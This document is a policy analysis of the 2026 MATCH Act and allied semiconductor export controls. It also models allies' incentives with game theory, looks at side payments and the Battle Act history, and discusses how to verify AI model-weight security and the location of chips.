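The last two steps included exceptions for allies that had controls of their own. The 2023 rule on printing machines did not apply if the exporting country already controlled the machine. It mainly affected two of ASML's older models, and it let Washington decide whether certain Chinese factories could receive them. In September 2024 the Dutch government took back those decisions by requiring its own licences for both models. Three months later, the United States exempted the Netherlands and Japan, but not South Korea or Taiwan, from its new rule on machines.

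The Dutch case is probably the best evidence that this kind of pressure can work. It isn't conclusive, since the Dutch government also gave security reasons for its decision. The demand was also small, because it concerned two models and the Dutch had already accepted the principle of controlling such machines.

### What the MATCH Act would do

The *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), or MATCH Act, would turn this approach into a standing threat with a deadline. The bill, introduced on 2 April, covers chipmaking machines that China cannot yet produce in large numbers and to the standard of the world's leading supplier. It names all immersion DUV machines, which print through a film of water, and several kinds of equipment for etching and depositing materials.

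The bill would require the American government to list the machines and ask allies to stop selling them anywhere in China. Allies would also have to stop all relevant sales to particular factories, including those of Huawei and other named Chinese companies. If an ally had not adopted equivalent controls within 150 days, the United States would have to impose its own controls on the ally's equipment, which it could do by restricting the use of essential American components. The bill would also cover foreign goods with any controlled American content, instead of applying the usual 25% threshold.

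The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) followed on 13 April. It describes the best path as a diplomatic agreement helped by "positive incentives", but only requires officials to brief Congress on what those incentives might be. Officials would have to certify that diplomacy had failed and that more delay would harm American security before controlling an ally's exports.

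Both bills allow one extension of up to 90 days if the ally is taking verifiable steps to adopt the controls. The United States could lift its controls when the ally adopted its own, but would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had materially weakened them. The penalty therefore depends on what the ally does, as the compliance condition requires.

Legislators softened some of the terms. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), written for the House Foreign Affairs Committee, gave allies 240 days and allowed a 60-day extension. It also required the government to send letters to the heads of foreign equipment companies, warning them of the penalties for violations.

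Servicing was also in dispute. The bills introduced in April define it to include training and remote software updates, and they require officials to refuse licences for it at the listed Chinese factories. The committee text required a licence but did not tell officials to refuse it. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg, reports that negotiators later settled on a similar requirement, under which ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China but would not face an outright ban. It also gives the period for allies as 150 days again.

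The softer rule could make a large difference to existing factories. A policy of refusing every licence would reduce their output, while a licence requirement lets American officials decide, and they could approve almost everything or almost nothing.

### The route through the defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*. In July, senators planned to add it to the annual defence policy bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, along with two bills on chips, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). The AI Overwatch Act would restrict sales of advanced chips to China, and the Chip Security Act is meant to stop smuggling. China's embassy in Washington said the measures would disrupt global supply chains.

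Congress has passed a defence policy bill every year for more than half a century. The Trump administration had been loosening controls on chips, but if the MATCH Act were part of that bill, a president who disliked the Act could stop it only by vetoing the whole bill.

On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the three measures. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico calling this "a significant endorsement". Faisal reports that Scott was the last legislator whose approval the plan needed, and that leaders expected to publish the defence bill within days. In early December the MATCH Act was close to inclusion in that bill but not yet law.

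### The case for the bill and the allies' reply

The sponsors argue that allied firms are selling what American firms may not. Senator Pete Ricketts says in *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from Rep. Baumgartner's office, that American restrictions are stronger than those of close allies, and that this "puts American companies last". He adds that China uses front companies to get around controls on particular companies, which is a reason to prefer a countrywide ban. Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer And Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* emphasizes security, saying that adversaries should not be able to buy "chokepoint" machines they cannot build themselves.

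These are different aims, although the same rule serves both. If American firms stop selling and Dutch or Japanese firms take the orders, the United States bears the cost of a control that achieves little. Making every firm stop solves that problem. But a European government may suspect that Congress cares as much about protecting American toolmakers from competition as it does about security.

The Dutch government objects most to the bill's reach over companies outside the United States. A foreign ministry spokesperson called such measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The Dutch also object on economic grounds. *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (IO+, 2026) reports that the bill could put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk.

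By 1 December the Dutch had the support of the European Commission and several major EU governments in opposing the MATCH Act, according to The Hague Insider's *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation* (2026). The Dutch parliament then warned Congress that the bill could undermine the technological lead it was meant to protect (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026). On 7 December The Hague Insider's *Dutch minister rushes to Washington to stop US MATCH Act chip restrictions* (2026) reported that Sjoerdsma, the trade minister, was making an urgent trip to Washington that week.

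### Would the threat work this time?

If the Dutch government is sure that the United States will carry out the threat, it gains very little by refusing to align, because ASML loses the Chinese sales either way. By adopting the controls, the government would at least keep the licensing decisions in The Hague. In the three-ally example, A would then be setting C's level of care directly instead of fining C for taking too little.

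An ally still has one reason to refuse to adopt controls itself. It would have to answer to Beijing for controls it adopted, but could say it had no choice if Washington overruled it. If the Dutch expect Chinese retaliation, they might prefer to protest loudly and let the Americans impose the rule.

Stan reports that Sjoerdsma told the Dutch parliament he would ask the American administration "to not enforce it" if the bill passed. He might succeed, because American officials would judge whether Dutch controls had "the same practical effect" as their own, and they could be generous. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* argues that the bill conflicts with the administration's wish for calmer trade relations with China. It adds that the Bureau of Industry and Security has lost many of the experts who negotiated earlier agreements.

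Europe could again order firms to ignore the American rules, as it did in 1982, but more recent experience suggests that orders alone wouldn't be enough. Since 1996, an EU law has forbidden European firms to comply with certain American sanctions. The EU extended the law in 2018 to cover renewed sanctions on Iran, but large companies such as the French oil company Total still left Iran because they could not risk losing access to American banks and customers. ASML is in a similar position because its San Diego factory makes light sources that are essential to its machines.

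The United States depends on ASML too, which limits what it can credibly threaten. TSMC needs ASML's machines to make Nvidia's chips. If Washington cut ASML off from all American parts, it would soon damage its own AI industry. Fines for particular sales, or a ban on American parts in machines bound for China, would hurt the United States much less, so ASML has more reason to fear them.

The 150-day deadline could be a problem even for a willing ally because, as CSIS points out, new controls take time. The Dutch needed about six months to bring in their 2023 rules, and Chinese factories stockpiled machines in the meantime. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan both controlled goods that the Wassenaar Arrangement doesn't cover, so CSIS goes too far in saying that they cannot.

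### What threats cost

An ally that gives in to a threat may become less helpful in ways that no law can prevent. CSIS notes that the Netherlands and Japan have often restricted sales and servicing quietly, partly to avoid provoking China. A public American mandate would make that discretion harder. It could also lead allies to worry that Washington might use tariffs, weapons or intelligence as leverage against them in the next dispute. Containment depends on allies reporting suspicious buyers and admitting their own lapses, and a government that expects punishment has less reason to do either.

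Chinese retaliation could hit companies far from the original dispute. In 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips. CSIS attributes the decision partly to American pressure. China retaliated, and the shortages that followed shut down Honda factories in Mexico. In April 2026 China issued regulations that brought its export controls and its measures against foreign sanctions into a single legal framework.

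The bill could also raise costs for American AI companies. CSIS warns that two Chinese memory chip makers, CXMT and YMTC, rely heavily on ASML's equipment, and that losing access to it would worsen a worldwide memory shortage. Memory prices had already risen by about 90% in the first quarter of 2026. The bill exempts existing factories in China owned by companies based elsewhere, which would protect Samsung and SK Hynix, the main makers of memory for AI chips. The greater risk is therefore to ordinary memory for computers and phones, which data centres also use.

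In the longer term, foreign firms may try to do without American technology, as European satellite makers did, and customers may turn to other suppliers. After the 1982 sanctions, for example, the American company Caterpillar lost much of its Soviet pipelayer business to Komatsu of Japan.

Under a 25% threshold, a firm can escape American control by replacing a few expensive parts. Under the MATCH Act's rule, any controlled American content is enough, so the firm would have to replace all of it, and the machine might still contain a chip made with American tools. For now that is too difficult for a company like ASML, so the rule could discourage it from replacing any American parts. But a maker of simpler equipment might manage it within a few years, and Washington would then need the cooperation of that firm's government to control its sales.

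## Side payments for carefulness

Even a threat that works leaves C worse off, so C resists it. A and B could pay C instead. When all three members raise their carefulness from 2 to the joint optimum of 6.67, A gains 35.8 and B gains 7.8, but C loses 10.9. If A and B pay C at least 10.9 and no more than their combined gain of 43.6, they can share the payment so that nobody loses. A could afford the minimum payment alone.

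### Why a gift isn't enough

Suppose A pays C 10.9 up front in return for a promise to raise its care to 6.67. C keeps the money whatever it does next. The payment hasn't changed what containment is worth to C or what care costs it, so C's best level of care is still 2. C's payoff is 2 if it keeps its promise and 12.9 if it returns to a care level of 2. A and B may already have raised their own care to 6.67 by the time C breaks its promise. If so, A's payoff is −9.1, compared with 22 without the deal.

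If the others stayed at 6.67, B would also lower its level, but only to 6, where its payoff is 18 instead of 17.8. A can pay B a little over 0.2 to stay at 6.67, or it can accept a common level of 6. The lower level reduces the group's total payoff by only 0.7 and cuts the payment C needs from 10.9 to 8.

If A can see exactly what the others do and pays each just enough to keep it from lowering its level of care, A will choose to pay for a level of 6.67. C always ends up with 2 and B with 18, so A keeps the rest of the group's gains and does best by maximizing the total. A's payoff is then 46.7, more than double its payoff at the best equilibrium.

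### Paying for what the others can see

A payment changes C's behaviour only if it depends on that behaviour. A can hold the money until it has checked C's care, and keep it if C has slipped. The arithmetic is the same as for penalties. If A would catch a slip only a quarter of the time, the payment must be 43.6, which is everything A and B gain from the deal. If detection is less likely than that, the required payment exceeds their gain.

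A payment motivates C only to the extent that carefulness improves C's chance of receiving it. If C expects to be paid 80% of the time when it is careful and 50% of the time when it isn't, only 30% of the payment counts as an incentive. C would then need 36.3, slightly more than A gains. Unreliable and poorly informed payers both have to offer more because they reduce the difference between these two probabilities.

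Unlike a penalty, a payment costs the most when it succeeds, because A has to pay every time C complies. Combining the two works better. A could pay C 10.9 to make the agreement acceptable and add a penalty of 32.7 for falling short, so C would lose 43.6 if caught. With a 25% chance of detection, that is enough to keep C at 6.67, and A never has to impose the penalty if C complies.

A could also pay C 4.67 for each unit of care above 2. C would raise its care to 6.67, beyond which another unit would cost it more than the payment plus its own benefit. This is expensive, at 21.8 in total, because A pays the same rate for C's cheap precautions as for its expensive ones. But C would lose only a small sum for a small lapse, and A's officials wouldn't have to decide whether a few badly judged licences justify cancelling the whole deal.

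### Money or help in kind

A could do some of C's security work itself, by sending engineers to protect a data centre or training licensing officers. *Weakest-link public goods* (Vicary and Sandler, 2002) studies the choice between giving money and giving this kind of help. Arce and Sandler (2021) explain that the better choice depends on who can produce the good more cheaply. When Ebola broke out in Zaire in 1995, a few donors with the right expertise sent medical staff and the rest sent cash.

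In the three-ally example, raising C's care from 2 to 6.67 costs 20.2 at C's prices. C would accept 10.9 in cash because it also gets 9.3 in extra containment. If A does the work itself, it pays the full cost, so with perfect detection, help in kind is better only if A can do the work for about 54% of what C would spend. With 25% detection, A would have to offer C 43.6 in cash. Help in kind is then better even if A is no more efficient than C, because A doesn't need to check on its own engineers.

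Arce and Sandler warn that aid gives a recipient a reason to do less. If C knows that A will fill any gap up to 6.67, it can drop the 2 units it would have provided alone. C then saves 2, and A's bill rises to 22.2. A can avoid this by promising a fixed amount of work on top of what C already does.

A can guard C's data centre, but it can't take over costs such as C's lost export sales. Help in kind therefore works better for protecting model weights than for controls on chipmaking machines, where most of the cost is lost business.

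Models of aid often assume that the reluctant country is poor. Give such a country money and it will spend part of it on the public good, with no conditions attached. Lei, Tucker and Vesely (2007), in *Foreign aid and weakest-link international public goods*, tested this with 140 students in New Zealand. Each student played 30 rounds with the same partner, one of them richer than the other. They could first make gifts, either of cash or directly to the partner's share of the public good, and then chose how much of what they had left to contribute. In theory both kinds of gift should have produced a level of 3. The averages over the last 20 rounds were:

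| Wealth of the two players | Best level without gifts | With cash gifts | With help in kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25 and 3.75 | 2 | 2.42 | 2.20 |
| 8.25 and 1.75 | 1 | 2.46 | 2.77 |

Cash worked better between players with nearly equal wealth, mainly because they matched each other's contributions more closely and wasted less. Help in kind worked better when wealth was very unequal, partly because the poorer player couldn't spend it on itself. Rich players who could choose preferred to give in kind, even where cash would have served them better.

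The Netherlands and South Korea aren't short of money, so we can infer little from the experiment about how they would respond to an unconditional gift. They are more like C, which could afford more care but doesn't want it.

Making care cheaper is a more promising approach. If A developed security tools that halved C's costs at every level, C would prefer a common level of 4 and would stay there without supervision. A would then get 40, B 16 and C 4, so all three would be better off than at 2, and A could spend up to 18 on the tools. This fits Barbieri and Malueg's finding that everyone benefits when one member's costs fall.

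### Which agreements hold together

Without payments, any agreement to go beyond the best equilibrium breaks up. Caparrós and Finus prove that with payments at least one such agreement is always stable, and that it leaves every member better off than with no agreement. An agreement passes their test if the members' total payoff is at least the sum of what each could get by leaving while the others carried on, because the group can then pay each member that amount and share out any surplus.

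A, B and C pass the test. The calculation, with the surplus of 6.7 split equally, is:

| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 22 | 10 | 2 | 34 |
| Agreement at 6.67, before payments | 57.8 | 17.8 | −8.9 | 66.7 |
| What the member gets if it alone stays out | 40 | 18 | 2 | 60 |
| Agreement at 6.67, after payments | 42.2 | 20.2 | 4.2 | 66.7 |

A pays 15.6, of which C receives 13.1 and B receives 2.4. B would gain from the agreement even without payment, but it is paid because it could do slightly better by letting A and C make a deal without it. A is also willing to pay less than it first appeared, because if it stayed out, B would still find it worthwhile to pay C to go to 4, and A would benefit from that level without paying. Joining is therefore worth 17.8 to A, about half of the 35.8 it gains compared with no agreement.

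The agreement can fail when more than one member values containment highly. Suppose B valued it at 12, as A does. The joint optimum would rise to 8.67, and C would need a payment of 22.2 to go that high. But A and B would each lose only 6.9 by staying out, since the other would still pay C to go to 7. Together they would contribute at most 13.9, so the three-member agreement would fail, and one of them would pay C while the other benefited without paying. Under the weakest-link rule, members gain nothing by free riding on each other's care, but those who might pay for care can gain by free riding on each other's payments.

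Caparrós and Finus (2020), in *The Corona-Pandemic*, describe the most favourable case as a group in which one or two members have a very strong interest in the good and many have an interest close to the average. In one of their earlier examples, three members with interests in the ratio 4 : 5 : 5 can't sustain an agreement even with payments, but adding a fourth with an interest of 10 makes the larger agreement stable. The supplier states may fit this pattern if the United States cares far more than the rest. But Japan or Taiwan might care nearly as much, and then each would have a reason to let the United States pay.

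The stability test covers only the decision to join or leave. Caparrós and Finus assume that members take the agreed level of care, so a deal can pass their test and still fail because C cheats. Their model also leaves out in-kind help.

### Marshall aid and the Battle Act

The United States tied aid to export controls from the start of the Marshall Plan in 1948. The law behind the plan required officials to withhold, where practicable, supplies that Western Europe would use to make products the United States refused to sell to the Soviet bloc. In October 1951 Congress replaced this clause with the Mutual Defense Assistance Control Act, usually called the Battle Act. According to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*, the House approved it unanimously and the Senate by 55 votes to 16.

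The act required the United States to end all military, economic and financial aid to a country that knowingly allowed embargoed goods to reach the Soviet bloc. The president could make an exception if cutting aid would clearly harm American security, but not for arms or atomic materials. Aid could resume only after he found that the country had taken adequate steps to comply. A country could also lose its aid if it did not give him enough information to judge whether it was cooperating on less sensitive goods. The act also offered technical advice on export controls to any country that wanted it.

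President Truman soon had to decide whether to carry out the threat. The Netherlands had allowed oil-drilling equipment to go to Poland, Italy a grinding machine to Romania, and Denmark a tanker to the Soviet Union. He continued aid to all three. On 30 December 1952 he also continued aid to Britain, France and Italy, which had shipped forging machines, ball bearings and other goods worth $2.5 million. He explained in a letter to Congress (Truman Library, 1952) that these shipments all fulfilled contracts or trade agreements made before the embargo lists took effect that January. In some cases the Soviet bloc had already delivered the timber, grain or coal it owed in exchange.

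Truman argued mainly that ending aid as a penalty would hurt the United States more than the shipments had. America had given Western Europe $25.8 billion since the war, and without further aid Britain, France and Italy couldn't have maintained their forces in NATO. He also argued that aid was a form of export control, because it let Western Europe buy less from the East. Italy still got an eighth of its imported coal from the Soviet bloc in 1951. If American aid stopped, Italy would need more Eastern coal and would have to sell more to pay for it.

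The act's threat was hard to believe because it was so large. A president who wanted to punish a sale of ball bearings had to end every kind of aid to a major ally or do nothing. Washington would have wanted to pay for NATO's armies even without an embargo, so it had little to gain by cutting off the money. A smaller payment, made only for export controls and reduced in proportion to each violation, would have been easier to withhold.

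The United States never cut off aid to a CoCom member under the Battle Act, whose provisions lapsed in 1979, according to the U.S. Code (2010). It was tougher on Ceylon (now Sri Lanka), a non-member where the United States had much less to lose than in France. After Ceylon agreed in 1952 to sell rubber to China, it received no American economic aid until 1956.

Scholars disagree about whether aid bought compliance. The Swedish economist Gunnar Adler-Karlsson argued in the 1960s that fear of losing aid pushed West European governments into a wider embargo than they wanted. Michael Mastanduno puts more weight on the Korean War, which made those governments more afraid of the Soviet Union, and on American officials' reluctance to put Europe's recovery at risk. Lisa Martin's work on economic sanctions suggests another way aid could have helped. She finds that allies cooperate more readily when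 the country leading the sanctions visibly bears costs.

The lack of aid cuts doesn't settle whether the threat worked, since a fully effective threat never has to be carried out. Some evidence suggests that the allies gave ground. When Washington asked them to freeze shipments they had already promised, they reviewed those shipments and cancelled about a quarter of them. But CoCom's embargo list shrank after January 1952, as the fighting in Korea ended and economic aid declined, and either change could explain that.

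### What Washington offers now

Today's supplier states don't depend on American aid, but Washington and American firms still offer them and other partners things they value:

| Payment | Who gives it | What the giver wants in return | Does it stop on defection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption from the 2024 rule on foreign-made machines (Netherlands, Japan) | US government, which gives up direct control of some sales | Comparable national controls | It can, if the controls lapse |
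| Permission to equip Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC plants in China | US government, which accepts more chipmaking in China | Limits on what each plant may install | For a plant that breaks its terms, but with no formal link to its government's policy |
| Chips for the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia | US government gives permission, and the buyers pay for the chips | Security, reporting and investment | New shipments can stop, but delivered chips stay |
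| Early access to frontier models for Britain's AISI | American developers | Safety testing | Access can end at once, but isn't tied to British export controls |

The exemption for the Netherlands and Japan comes closest to the side payment required by the theory. It goes to countries with their own public controls, and Washington can withdraw it. But it rewards a country for having rules, and lax licensing under those rules is harder to detect.

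Washington's exemptions for Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC plants in China were a side payment with no clear condition, and it later withdrew them. American export controls in October 2022 would have cut off the plants' supply of American tools, so Washington gave the three companies one-year exemptions and later made them indefinite. In August 2025 it announced that it would end the exemptions for Samsung and SK Hynix, calling them a loophole that put American companies at a disadvantage, and TSMC's plant in Nanjing soon lost its exemption too. The companies then received annual licences for 2026.

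An annual licence is a better incentive than an indefinite one because Washington can refuse to renew it. But neither South Korea nor Taiwan had loosened its controls before the exemptions ended, and Taiwan had recently tightened its own. A government that loses a benefit for reasons unrelated to its conduct will give less weight to the next offer. Rewarding cooperation with these licences also weakens containment somewhat, because they keep advanced factories running in China. Washington has tried to limit this by licensing only existing operations, not expansion or upgrades.

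The Gulf agreements have more explicit conditions. In 2024 the Emirati AI company G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems as it secured a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft. In May 2025 the United States and the Emirates announced a partnership that included a five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, and the Emirates promised to align their security rules with America's and prevent the diversion of chips. That November the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, subject to security and reporting requirements.

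Delivering the chips in batches gives Washington repeated chances to halt sales. A buyer that lets chips leak risks losing the next shipment, and it will want newer chips every few years. The buyer has less reason to prevent leaks if it expects the sales to end soon anyway.

These deals reward investment as well as carefulness. Washington linked early licences for the Emirates to Emirati investment in the United States, so a generous investor may expect officials to overlook weak security. The chips also create part of the danger, because neither Gulf state had large stocks of them to guard until America agreed to supply them. The deals may still have improved containment if, without them, the two states would have built with Huawei's chips and given Chinese developers access.

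Early access to models could make an ally either less or more careful. It lets the ally repair its own networks first, which leaves it less reason to prevent a leak. But early access is valuable only while outsiders don't have the model, which gives the ally more reason to prevent one. If exclusive access raised C's benefit from each unit of containment from 2 to 5, C would want a common level of 5 without further payment. The second effect is probably larger for an ally that uses the models heavily in its industry or armed forces than for one whose institute only tests them.

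Nobody has offered to pay the Dutch government as much as it stands to lose. ASML keeps roughly half of its revenue after production costs. If the $9 billion of its sales at risk under the MATCH Act is an annual figure, full compensation would be about $4.5 billion a year, or about 1% of Nvidia's current annualised revenue. That is small enough that cost alone doesn't rule out a deal, but it wouldn't cover Chinese retaliation against other Dutch firms, and Congress might refuse to subsidise a foreign company.

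### Paying allies that threaten to slip

The usual objection to side payments is that they reward bad behaviour. They also give members a reason to misstate what they want, as Arce and Sandler note. C could claim that containment is worth only 1 to it, so that raising its care to 6.67 would appear to leave it 16.1 worse off instead of 10.9. It could make the claim convincing by cutting its care from 2 to 1 for a year. C would lose 0.5 that year, while A would lose 10.5 and B 4.5. If A then raised its offer to match, C would gain an extra 5.2 every year.

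Despite the objection, A still has reason to pay, because paying 16.1 would leave it better off than going without the agreement. But the objection does give A reason to set the amount in a way that C can't influence by being careless. A could base it on C's sales to the outsider before talks began, or on an independent estimate of what a security upgrade costs. A could also offer equipment and training that are useful only for containment, since a member that doesn't need them has less reason to demand them.

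Paying C might encourage B to make threats as well, but B's would be less convincing because B prefers level 6 to level 2 and would lose 8 by holding the group at the lower level. A can refuse to pay members that would raise their care anyway, provided it knows which ones they are. Bayer and Urpelainen (2013), in *Funding global public goods*, point out that recipients' demands may also depend on whether donors offer money singly or through a joint fund. If A and B bargain separately, C can play them off against each other, whereas a joint offer leaves it with only one payer.

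Members that were careful without being paid are harder to treat fairly. The Dutch, for example, gave up sales of ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines to China without compensation. A scheme that pays only for new restrictions would give them nothing and might lead other governments to wait for an offer before acting. Paying for old restrictions too would remove that incentive, but the extra money would buy no more containment unless the Dutch would otherwise have lifted theirs.

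## Checking how careful each member is

Penalties and conditional payments only work if the others notice when C is careless, and lax licensing or poor data-centre security is hard to see from outside. The allies may never see the results either, because a thief who copies model weights has good reason to keep quiet.

### What a leak tells the others

Suppose C's site is either careful, with a 1% yearly risk of theft, or careless, with a 20% risk, and A thinks the two are equally likely. A careless site has about a one-in-three chance of going five years without a theft, so after five such years A should still see a 26% chance that C is careless. If the allies discover only a quarter of thefts, five years without a *known* theft should lower A's estimate only from 50% to 44%.

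Even when a leak is discovered, the allies may not be able to tell which member was careless. The stolen file is the same whichever site it came from, and every host has a reason to blame another.

This means that punishing leaks instead of carelessness requires a very large penalty. Suppose care cuts C's yearly risk from 20% to 1%, and the allies discover a quarter of thefts and trace half of those to the right site. Being careful then lowers C's yearly chance of punishment by only about 2.4 percentage points. To outweigh the 10.9 that C gains by dropping back from 6.67 to 2, the penalty would have to be about 459, compared with 43.6 if inspectors caught one lapse in four. A payment that A withholds only after a traced theft would have to be just as large. No member could offer that much, because the whole group's payoff at the joint optimum is only 66.7.

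Discovering a leak late also does not remedy it, as the Toshiba case showed. If outsiders trail the best AI models by about four months, a leak hidden for a year would be discovered only after they had caught up with the leaked model anyway. Allies therefore need to check one another's precautions before anything leaks.

### Five levels of security for weights

RAND, an American research institute, published a scale for this purpose in 2024, in *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each of its five security levels describes the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop:

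| Level | Attacker | Rough resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | Several days and $1,000 |
| 2 | Skilled individual | Several weeks and $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal group or insider | Ten professionals, several months and $1 million |
| 4 | Leading intelligence service, in a routine operation | 100 people, a year and $10 million |
| 5 | The same service, in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years and $1 billion |

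RAND identified 38 kinds of attack on weights. A developer that defends well against 37 of them may still lose its weights through the 38th, so something like the weakest-link rule applies inside a single company too. In 2024, RAND thought companies could not yet reach level 5 and would probably need help from national security agencies to do so.

The allies worry most about a hostile state, so they need to know whether the leading developers have reached level 4. For this they rely mostly on what the companies say. When Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, its aim was closest to level 3. It intended to stop most criminal groups but did not claim the same for state programmes that target the company specifically.

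Nobody holds AI developers to a common standard. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, says that developers write their own safeguards with "virtually no oversight", and that outside researchers usually step in only after something has gone wrong. It proposes that federal agencies publish a hazard scale within six months, with required safeguards at each level. It also proposes that they place independent examiners inside the companies, much as the Pentagon already stations inspectors in its contractors' factories.

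Examiners of this kind would help Washington, but The Hague and Tokyo would learn nothing unless the examiners could also report to them. Allies cannot read all of the American rules either. The Trump administration had not published its framework for reviewing new models when Conner (2026) asked, in *The Many Open Questions*, whether the framework would stop developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain's AISI gets early access to models, but its tests of GPT-6.2 Astra measured the model's capabilities, not how well OpenAI guarded it.

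### Should governments guard the laboratories?

*Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026), published by Just Security, argues that the government should take charge of protecting the leading laboratories as a national security responsibility, rather than leave it to private businesses. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* makes a similar case for unreleased models.

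Economic theory suggests that developers will spend too little on security, because most of the harm from a theft falls on other people. Suppose a theft would cost the developer 10 and everyone else 90. A measure that removes a 20% risk of theft saves the developer 2 on average and everyone else 18. If it costs 5, the developer will not buy it, although it is worth four times its price. A company also has less information than the state. It cannot read intelligence files on the people it hires, and it may not hear about a planned attack that a government has detected.

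Governments lose secrets too, as the US Navy did to John Walker. A government protecting frontier AI can promise its allies that it will meet a standard, which a company can't do. But officials would probably classify the details, leaving allies with less to inspect.

An ally could still check a good deal without learning secrets. The United States and its partners could agree on a list of requirements and choose an examiner they all trust to report only which level each site had reached. They could also have a team attack a site and report only whether it got in. Either method gives a few more people detailed knowledge of the defences, so the allies would have to keep the teams small. Sovereignty is the harder problem, since a government that sends examiners into an ally's data centres must expect the ally to ask for the same access to its own. The United States would have to admit the most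 examiners because it has the most weights to guard.

### Finding out where the chips are

Chips are easier to check than weights because they are physical objects that have to be somewhere. The main methods are:

| Method | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to the buyer | Which chips are on site that day | What happens between visits |
| Inventory reports | What the owner says it has | False or careless reports |
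| Timed signals | The farthest a chip can be from a known point | The exact building, and who is using the chip |
| Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence | The identity and location of enrolled chips | Chips outside the scheme, and who is using them |
| Compliance hardware | Whether computing on a chip follows agreed rules | Chips built without it |

Sellers and officials already visit buyers after delivery. These visits, called *end-use checks*, can catch large discrepancies. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed, for example, it initially could not account for about 50,000 chips. But an American inspector has no right to enter a building in Malaysia unless the owner or the Malaysian government agrees. One way to get that agreement is to make it a condition of sale. When the US Commerce Department let G42 and Humain buy chips, it said it would monitor whether they met its security and reporting requirements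 (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*).

The Chip Security Act, one of the bills Congress was about to add to the defence bill in early December 2026, would make some form of checking compulsory. According to Faisal, the Commerce Department would have to ensure that someone tracks the location of advanced chips sold abroad or monitors inventories of them. Senator Tom Cotton's original version of May 2025 also required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

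The Chip Security Act leaves the choice of method open, so its effect depends heavily on the officials who apply it. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version that a House committee passed in March, which permits "periodic" on-site audits as only one of several methods. Rehman, who has no legal training, argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections are. The bill also gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement, which is a long time when the lead it protects may last only months.

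### Timing a signal

The most demanding method in the bill measures how long a chip takes to answer a signal. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that a server at a known location contacts the chip, which replies with proof of its identity. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after *t* milliseconds, the signal has gone out and back in that time, so

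distance ≤ 150 × *t* kilometres

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip after 3 milliseconds, the chip is at most 450 kilometres away, so it could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in China. A slow reply proves much less, because the network may have caused the delay.

The method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to an estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). This is enough to show that a chip has not gone to China, but not to tell two neighbouring data centres apart. Tracking therefore helps against smuggling, but it cannot show who is using a chip. If a Chinese company rents one in Malaysia, legally or illegally, the signal still comes back from Malaysia, as expected.

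It also would not catch chips that a foundry makes for a disguised customer. CSIS reports that Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. To catch this, TSMC would have had to find out who its customers really were.

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026) still describes timed signals, backed by physical inspections, as the best available system. CSET expects the system to produce leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs, but warns that the system's shortcomings have received too little attention. It recommends letting industry test several methods before the government settles on one. It also wants a single body to record where each chip should be, even after resale, and a certified third party to run the servers.

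The industry has argued more about feasibility than about these limits. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). In *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, Hoefer (2025) said that tracking was not yet viable and might do more harm than good. Nvidia's own product has since weakened the claim that tracking is not viable.

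### Nvidia's tracking software

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software lets them verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the US Bureau of Industry and Security. It covers more than 100,000 chips so far, fewer than the 136,000 that Megaspeed alone reportedly imported.

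Nvidia's announcement gave no starting date or list of chip models, and did not say what would happen to a company that refused. According to Voltgrid News, the software relies on signed reports that work only on Nvidia's two newest generations of chips. That leaves out the older H100s and H200s, which prosecutors say smugglers have already been selling. Nvidia also profits from the sales it would be checking, the kind of conflict of interest that CSET's third party is meant to avoid.

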